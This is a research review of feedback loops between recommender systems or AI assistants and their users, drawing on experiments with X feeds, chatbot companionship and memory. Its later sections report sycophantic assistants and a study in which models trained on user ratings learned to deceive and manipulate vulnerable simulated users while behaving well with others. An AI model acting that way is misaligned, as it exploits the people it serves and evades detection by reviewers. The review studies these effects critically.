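In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed, which contained only posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed surveys at both the start and the end of the experiment.

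Before the study, 76 percent of participants had used the default algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The lottery switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 chronological users and off for about half of the 3,759 algorithmic users, so it created two experiments.

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.25) and moved opinions to the right. An index of all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

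- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7)
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2)
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0)

Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations (−0.12 to 0.01), and the opinion index changed by 0.02. The interval calculated from the index's published P-value is about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 that would have exactly reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on.

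Neither switch changed partisanship or *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the other party compared with one's own). The estimated effects on an index of the two were −0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations.

The table gives the percentages in each of the four groups. The last column covers only the 2,387 people whose followed accounts the researchers could collect.

| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | Prioritises Republican issues | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follows a conservative account |
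|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 | 8.0 |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 11.7 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 | 9.8 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 | 10.0 |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

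### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates for the opinion index would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a rough interval of 0.05 to 0.24, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. The asymmetry is inconsistent with a linear model in which everyone responds alike. Tastes that change slowly can't explain it on their own, because in such a model seven weeks without the algorithm would undo as much as seven weeks with it had done.

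Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on stored state, in which the algorithm shows people accounts they don't yet follow, they follow some of them, and they keep following them after the algorithm is turned off. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. The share of posts from political activists was 5.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and the share from news organisations was 15.5 points lower. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 points higher, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. Users whom the lottery moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32).

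The best evidence for this explanation comes from the chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm. These feeds contain only followed accounts, so any change in them must come from which accounts people follow or how much those accounts post. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60 percent, higher than in the feeds of those who had not switched. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

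Stored state can produce the asymmetry only if the follows also level off. Suppose the algorithm leads each new user to follow five conservative accounts in the first few weeks and none after that. Switching it on adds five follows. Long-term users keep those five if it is switched off and gain no more if it is left on, so switching it off doesn't change how many accounts they follow. If the algorithm instead kept adding follows at a steady rate, users who left it would end up with fewer than those who stayed, and the effects of switching it on and off would be symmetrical.

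Switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative content in people's feeds by 0.35 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.64), but switching it off did not change the share significantly. People who left the algorithm kept seeing about as much conservative content as before, so the experiment can't show whether their opinions would have lasted without that exposure. A model in which opinions respond quickly to exposure, and exposure depends on follows, fits the results just as well as one in which opinions are permanent.

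The experiment also cannot measure the direct effect of conservative posts. Dividing the change in opinion by the change in conservative content gives about 0.35, but the assigned feed is not a valid instrument for that content because it also changed how much people saw from news organisations and entertainers, which could have affected their opinions separately.

A more basic problem is that the two comparisons involve different people, since nobody in the study switched to the algorithm and then back. The chronological users had all rejected X's default, and they were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's demographics, and the asymmetry remained. They also found that people with the typical traits of chronological users did not respond differently unless they had been using that feed. But people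 who reject a default may want more control over what they read, or react more strongly to unfamiliar posts, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences.

The multiple equilibria discussed earlier could also produce an asymmetry. A better test would switch users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one for seven weeks, then switch a random half of them back. For some of those switched back, it would also delete the follows they added during the seven weeks.

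### A sleep campaign that changed later recommendations

The short-video experiment with celebrity sleep reminders, introduced earlier, provides better evidence on how the system responded to its users. The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyses 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 from the control group.

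For users in the treatment group, the platform added a bonus to the night-time ranking scores of reminders from 28 celebrities, and it removed the bonus for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Each treated user therefore received at most one boosted video, while a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. Reminders reached 18.5 percent of the treatment group and 2.3 percent of the control group.

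The 14.75 percent rise in late-night use is an average across the whole treatment group, whose total use rose by 2.18 percent. The paper also estimates the effect on users who saw a reminder only because of the boost, at 93 percent of the control group's average late-night use. That figure exaggerates the proportional change, because about a third of all users never opened the app at night that week, which lowers the average. Users who could receive a reminder were already using the app at night, so they probably started well above it.

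In a weekly analysis, the effect on late-night use was 13.8 percent during the campaign, 6.9 percent a week later and 3.6 percent after eight weeks. Between the first and eighth weeks it shrank by about 9 percent a week, which looks more like a slow return to the old equilibrium than a move to a new one. The lasting effect on total use is much less certain. It was 0.8 to 1.0 percent for six weeks, with intervals that included zero or barely excluded it, and was undetectable after that.

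The researchers have four main pieces of evidence that the recommender had learned from responses to the reminders:

- **The mix of recommendations changed and stayed changed.** In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group, and the share of celebrity entertainment was 0.6 percent higher. The share of videos about books was 2.4 percent lower. These are proportional changes, so gaming rose only from about 3.9 to 4.1 percent of the feed.
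- **The changes followed an existing pattern.** Categories that had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans before the experiment gained the most.
- **Users' acceptance did not clearly follow that pattern.** People watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category. The gains were not significantly related to a category's closeness to celebrity content, as one might expect if the reminders had worked as advertising for it.
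- **Live-streams were unaffected.** The campaign did not alter the ranking of live-streams, and the time people spent watching them did not change.

The first piece of evidence is the strongest. The platform assigned the boost at random and had removed it by the time of the later feeds, so something that happened during the campaign must have changed them. The evidence on what the system learned is weaker. If the system had discovered an interest in celebrities, celebrity videos should probably have gained more than gaming videos. Treated users also spent more time on the app at night, when people may watch more games and anime, which could also have changed the mix of videos.

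The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence of a closed loop. A random change in exposure altered what people did, and the system's later recommendations changed too. This resembles the feedback test described earlier, where developers add random numbers to predictions and look for traces of them in later predictions. However, the treatment and control groups share one model, so the difference between them must come mostly from what the system stored about each user. The experiment does not measure the effect of retraining the shared model.

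The loop could work this way even if nobody's preferences had changed, because the system may have found tastes that users already had. We can't tell from the log whether this happened or whether users discovered or acquired new tastes. To find out, the platform would have needed to give both groups the same menu after the campaign.

### Experiments with null or small effects

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The study lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users moved to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.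 But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

In the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, researchers also tested reducing content from like-minded sources and, separately, reducing reshared posts. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, summarises these experiments, neither of which changed attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to depolarise people. This conclusion is more careful than saying the algorithms had no influence, since nearly everyone in these studies had already been using them.

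*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in total on a website built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations, of which two or three, depending on the version, shared the perspective of the video just watched. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

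The recommendations affected what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The difference between the two versions was also modest, since a person picking at random would stay with the same perspective on three of four choices in one version and two of four in the other. The assigned first video did affect people with moderate views, so the surveys could detect some change. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects of long exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

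Their site did not learn from its users, so it offers no evidence about how YouTube responds to what people watch. Bots can test this because they have no preferences that could change. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which bots first imitated people with a history of extremist viewing and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier history. This suggests that what people watch can affect YouTube's recommendations only briefly, whereas users on X keep following an account until they unfollow it.

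*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect on people's feelings towards the other party. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered their algorithmic feeds for seven days. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. In one experiment, it moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. In the other, it added such posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

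The researchers measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but two separate experiments found effects in the expected directions, and surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the final survey. The researchers did not survey people again, so we don't know how long the change in warmth lasted.

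### How far the differences between studies explain the results

The results of the Meta and X experiments are compatible. Neither experiment detected an effect on political attitudes when people stopped using the feed algorithm. Only the X experiment also tested starting to use it, and opinions changed when people did. Prior exposure to the algorithm could therefore explain the difference in results, but nobody has shown that switching on Facebook's algorithm would change opinions.

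The difference between chronological and algorithmic feeds also varies by platform. On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed contained more political content than the algorithmic feed, while on X it contained slightly less (46.5 percent of posts, compared with 50.2). X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts at the time of the study. There would be little reason to expect the same political effect from both experiments, even if their users had been identical.

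Short exposure could well explain the YouTube result, but it probably doesn't explain the Meta result. In the earlier example with slow tastes and feedback, a constant push produces 1 percent of its eventual effect after one day, 9 percent after a week, 47 percent after seven weeks and 69 percent after 90 days. A 30-minute session could easily miss an effect that builds up this slowly. A three-month experiment on Facebook should have revealed much of it, unless tastes change even more slowly or people kept seeing the content that mattered. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within a week, so at least some feelings respond quickly.

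X's algorithm changed views on Ukraine and Trump but not partisanship, perhaps because many people hold only weak opinions about current events, whereas party loyalty can last for decades. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party in seven days. Their extension removed most of the posts they expected to cause hostility. Switching between X's two feeds changes many kinds of content at once and may have changed how many of those posts people saw by much less. The two results are compatible if these posts do make people more hostile but the algorithmic feed didn't contain many more of them than the chronological feed.

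These explanations are plausible, but the experiments differ in several ways, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. We would learn more from an experiment that varied only the length of exposure, or that made the same change in content for new and long-term users of one feed, than from another comparison between platforms.

### What simulations can add

Simulations can cover years and vary one factor at a time, but the modeller has to decide how users behave. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, described in the first section, shows how much this decision matters. It covers 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners over 24 months, with eight recommenders that retrain monthly. The share of choices users take from the recommender ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

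Individual consumption narrowed over time at all these levels, including zero, so the recommender can't be the general cause. The user behaviour assumed in the simulation is a more likely cause. When simulated users choose alone, 40 percent of the items they consider are among those they have consumed most often, and another 40 percent are currently popular with everyone.

The measure of variety may contribute too. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person has consumed every item equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate. Suppose a shopper always spends half their purchases on coffee and the other half on things they have never bought before. Their Gini coefficient is 0.17 after four purchases and 0.41 after twenty, although their habits have not changed. A coefficient that rises as a person's history grows is therefore weak evidence that their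 consumption is narrowing.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, had used nearly the same model of users and concluded that the feedback loop makes individual purchases more varied. The later paper attributes such findings to comparing the final states of simulation runs with different levels of recommender use. That comparison is still relevant to a platform deciding how prominently to display recommendations, because it estimates the effect of more recommendations.

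The market-wide results are easier to attribute to the recommender because they change with how much people use it. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for total purchases across items rose from 0.71 when nobody used it to 0.95 when everyone always did, so a few items came to dominate sales. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller, which is a reason to test each market separately. Like the simulations by Chaney and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, these results show what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes, not that real Amazon shoppers have become more alike.

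### Which arrow each study tested

No study measured how a change in preference affected the feed, so for the running example's arrow from preference to exposure, the table shows the effect of users' behaviour on what they see later. Changes in users' behaviour are in a separate column.

| Study | Size and length of treatment | Exposure → behaviour | Exposure → attitudes or preferences | Behaviour → later exposure |
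|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 users, 7 weeks | More engagement and more conservative follows | Policy views moved right, with no change in partisanship or affective polarisation | More conservative posts in the chronological feed, through follows |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 users, 7 weeks | No significant change in engagement or follows | No detectable effect | No significant change in the political content of the chronological feed |
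| *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* | 200,000 users, 1 week, with 8 weeks of follow-up | More use, especially late at night | Not measured | Mix of recommendations changed for at least 8 weeks |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 users on each platform, 3 months | Less use | No detectable effect | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, 15 to 30 minutes | Different videos and viewing times | No substantial effect of recommendations | Not tested, because the site did not learn |
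| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users, 7 days | No significant change in engagement | Warmth towards the other party changed by 2 to 3 degrees | Not tested |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | 1,387 simulated users, 24 simulated months | Assumed | Not measured | Built into the simulation through monthly retraining |

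## Evidence on AI assistants and chatbots

Researchers can randomise an assistant's behaviour more easily than a platform's feed. A few lines of hidden instructions can make the same language model flatter people, challenge them or refer to what they said yesterday. Several recent trials have varied assistants in this way, or varied what people discussed with them, and then asked people whom they would turn to for advice or support. These trials test whether assistants change their users, but there is much less evidence on whether those changes affect later models.

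### Whom people choose to confide in

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a stranger who was also taking part in the study. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a stranger.

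This is a large effect, but the strangers may account for most of it. Of the 529 people in the analysis who talked to the AI, 67.7 percent had already chosen an AI before the conversation, so their choices barely moved. Among the 415 who talked to a stranger, the share choosing an AI fell from 62.2 to 45.5 percent. They found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected. The question was worded slightly differently the second time, and there was no comparison group without a conversation, so the experiments can't show how much each kind of conversation contributed.

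People also revised their beliefs about AI. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support about a point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted to talk to a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as the people who chose AI had rated it beforehand. This looks more like people discovering a preference they already had than forming a new one.

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial to look for lasting change, which is hard to measure straight after a short chat. In the trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive personal prompts, receive non-personal prompts, or talk about anything. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human or both.

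| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Change in choosing AI (points) | Change in choosing a human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Across all participants, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the rise could partly reflect outside causes, such as AI becoming more popular that month. The comparison between groups is more informative. With first-day answers held fixed, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.0 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95 percent interval 2.1 to 4.4), and 2.3 times as high in the open-ended group (1.6 to 3.3). The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group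 (0.38 to 0.83).

The table shows a worrying gap of 11.4 points between the personal and non-personal groups on the first day. With about 330 people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. Selective dropout may explain it. The analysis covers 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, and those who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Adjusting for first-day answers removes the initial gap, but not any difference in how the remaining participants in each group would have changed anyway. On the other hand, the gap doubled over time, whereas an accidental gap would normally shrink.

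### The same trial and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports other outcomes from this 28-day trial, which also randomised whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and socialising with other people. The two papers don't conflict, since a month of personal conversations could change whom people say they would confide in without making them measurably lonelier. But both papers describe the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

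Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Nobody randomised this extra use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Regressing preference on exposure in a platform's log has the same problem. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness. Following people over time helps to establish the order of events, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

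404 Media reports a randomised trial in which new college students exchanged texts with either a chatbot or a randomly chosen person. Only texting with the person had a significant effect on loneliness.

Average effects may also hide a small group of heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a companion paper to the 28-day trial, analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A trial of a thousand ordinary adults would probably include few such users, but they could still greatly affect later models if developers train on emotional conversations in proportion to how often they occur.

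### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In the 28-day trial, people were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. However, people who already liked confiding in an AI probably shared more feelings for it to validate. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* by randomising validation itself. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant that affirmed their views, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants used the same model, GPT-4o.

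People rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. The preference for friends and family was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19, or 0.19 standard deviations). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70, d = 0.20). The researchers detected no difference in how much time people spent with others, how well other people understood them, or how open they were to being wrong.

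The result on advice is weaker evidence of a preference shift than it seems, because the two groups rated different assistants. If people like a flattering assistant more, they will rate it closer to their friends even if their tastes have not changed. To detect a preference shift, the researchers could have asked both groups at the end to choose between their friends and the same neutral assistant. The result on social satisfaction doesn't have this problem, since both groups rated their own social lives, but the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure.

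Both results come from weekly surveys, and the group without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so neither result shows the effect of using AI compared with not using it. The trial does isolate the effect of affirmation, which after 12 conversations is small but not trivial for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Repeated use and personalisation

Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, but commercial assistants increasingly remember their users. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, hypothesize that memory may strengthen the feedback loop. An assistant can tailor a reply to a person's latest objection, whereas a social media feed mostly selects from existing posts, and memory could carry this adaptation into later sessions.

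A Google DeepMind trial, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), tested part of the feedback loop. Over five days, 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. One had no information about them, one received a summary of their previous sessions, and one received a profile based on a long survey they had completed beforehand.

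Most of the changes appeared in all three groups. People's sense of closeness to the model rose by about 0.15 points per session, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14. Memory added 0.03 points per session to the rise in closeness, but this was not statistically significant. A rough 95 percent interval for the effect runs from −0.03 to 0.09, so the trial doesn't rule out memory speeding up the growth of closeness by half. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to chat history had no detectable effect on social or emotional health but led people to see the AI more as a friend and less as a tool.

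There were some differences between the groups:

- **Disclosure.** The number of personal details in people's messages rose by 0.16 per session in the group without personalisation and by 0.25 in the memory group. People's own reports of how much they disclosed did not differ.
- **Comfort with asking humans.** People in the survey group ended up more comfortable asking experts for advice than those without personalisation, by 0.30 points.
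- **Advice.** After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the model's advice. The memory version had nothing to remember at that point, so memory itself can't explain the difference. Its instructions might, because they told it how to personalise its replies.

The disclosure result matters most for the feedback loop because people who disclose more give the assistant more to remember. However, it comes from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the number of tests.

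Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't be sure that talking to the model caused the changes that all the groups shared. People may rate anything as more useful once they are used to it, and the analysis includes only those who completed all five days. The table separates these shared changes from differences between groups, for which random assignment can support causal claims.

| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Change over time | Difference between assigned groups |
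|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 5 minutes | AI or human partner | Little change after talking to AI, and a move towards humans after talking to a stranger | 24.6 points more chose AI after talking to AI |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Topic | Share choosing AI rose by 6.5 points overall | Rise was 12.8 points larger with personal than with non-personal topics |
| Fang and colleagues, same 28 days | Topic, and text or voice | Can't be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone used it | No significant effects on loneliness or socialising |
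| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI | Smaller gap between AI and friends as advisers, and lower social satisfaction, with the sycophantic AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | No personalisation, memory or survey profile | Closeness, competence and usefulness rose in every group | Mostly none, with exceptions for disclosure and advice |

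### How user ratings shaped a model

In the other half of the loop, users influence the next version of the model. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update included a reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

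OpenAI's checks before the launch included an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

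The last study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests why an A/B test might favour such a model. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic assistant 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a model on choices like these would be rewarding it for affirming users.

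The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that users' reactions can alter a model in ways its developer did not intend, but not that ChatGPT had first changed those users. People may have liked agreeable answers long before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI does not suggest that earlier versions had taught them to. The update was also too short-lived to show whether months of flattery would have changed users' ratings of the next version.

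Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users for better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

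That pattern is hard to detect by sampling. A reviewer who reads 30 conversations from randomly chosen users has a 55 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The experiment used 2024 models and simulated users, so it shows what training on ratings can produce, not how often it happens in products. Developers such as Cursor have since moved closer to this setup, although a programmer's reaction to broken code is probably harder to manipulate than a lonely person's reaction to praise.

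### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population becomes confident of something false. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, an AI adviser and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, and each of them takes a new noisy measurement in every round. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own. Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent evidence, even though the AI's belief already includes what each person told it earlier. People therefore count their own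 evidence twice, pass the result back to the AI, and count it again.

One trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

which is a loop gain, like ab in the running example. Qiu and colleagues prove that if it is below 1, everyone's belief converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident of a wrong number. At a gain of 1.1, the measurements from the first ten trips round the loop end up with 61 percent of the total weight, however many measurements people take later. At a gain of 0.9, their share shrinks towards zero.

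With 100 people, the gain exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1, which the researchers call a relatively weak condition. The condition is weak only because the AI treats 100 people as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If the AI instead averaged its users, so that their weights added up to 1, the gain would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The researchers similarly note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. They add that fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire independently of people, would work against lock-in.

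In the simulation, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a contested question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert, but this expert only summarised the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the expert and updated their views. On all four questions, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion. This shows that the mechanism can operate in ordinary language. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and language models may give up their opinions more readily than humans do.

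### Whether the drops in diversity show a feedback loop

The real data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models for about a year. After removing suspected automated traffic, Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, from general to specific, and their main measure reflects how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in that tree.

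The study looked for sudden bends in the diversity trend on three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three dates. Results on other measures were mostly similar for two of the switches but mixed for the third. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations.

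Changes in who used the site could have produced such a bend. Suppose the conversations are spread evenly over ten topics, so that two random conversations share a topic 10 percent of the time. A new version then attracts newcomers who all ask about the same one of those topics and account for 30 percent of conversations. Two random conversations now share a topic 18 percent of the time, although the original users ask about the same topics as before.

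To address this, the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and compared each person's messages before and after version changes. Diversity fell on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (p = 0.07). These results make it less likely that newcomers are the whole explanation, but the size of any effect on individuals remains very uncertain.

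Even when a study follows the same people, what they use the service for can change. Someone might move their essay writing to a new version because it writes better, and keep using another model for everything else. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their tasks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, though they doubt that this explains the large difference in moral and political concepts. Uses can also change quickly across a whole service. OpenAI said in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

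Automated traffic is another possible cause of the falling diversity. The filter removed conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others. Putting these conversations back strengthened the evidence for a fall. Programs that varied their prompts enough to escape the filter could therefore account for some of the remaining drop.

The most serious problem would remain even if the version switches did make users' messages less diverse. A switch changes the replies people receive, so the bend is at most evidence that replies affect what users write. It doesn't establish that the new version behaved differently because its developer had trained it on data from users whom an earlier version had influenced. A model trained on no user data could produce the same bend, for instance by declining to discuss certain political questions. The researchers call their evidence preliminary,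 say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and recommend randomised trials.

### The assistant's causal graph

An assistant with memory has two feedback loops, which share their first three variables:

- **Fast loop, for one user:** reply → preference → response → memory → next reply
- **Slow loop, for all users:** reply → preference → response → training data → new model → next reply

"Response" here covers everything a user sends back, including messages and ratings. The reply also has a direct arrow to the response, because people react to what an assistant has just said even if their preferences stay the same. The fast loop can complete a cycle overnight. The slow loop is only complete when the developer releases a new version, and through it one user can influence everyone else.

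| Arrow | Loop | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Reply → preference | Both | Yes for stated preferences, from Shi and colleagues. The evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues is less direct |
| Reply → response | Both | Yes. People chose the sycophantic assistant more often than chance in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Preference → response | Both | Not tested separately |
| Response → memory | Fast | None needed, since developers build this arrow into the software |
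| Memory → next reply | Fast | Yes. The memory group in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues found the replies more personal |
| Response → new model | Slow | Yes with simulated users, from Williams and Carroll. For a deployed assistant, OpenAI gives its own account of what happened |
| Changed preference → new model | Slow | None |

The last row is a path through several arrows, and it is the path that would make the slow loop a loop of changing preferences. Separate evidence for each step would not show how strong the whole path is. A change in preference might be too small to noticeably affect the ratings, or a developer might filter out its effects before training.

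The running example shows how much a trial could miss. Suppose P is a user's preference for affirmation and E is how affirming the replies are. Split the coefficient b = 0.9 into 0.3 that works through the user's own memory and 0.6 that works through retraining on the average user:

E = 0.3P + 0.6P̄ + cZ + U_E

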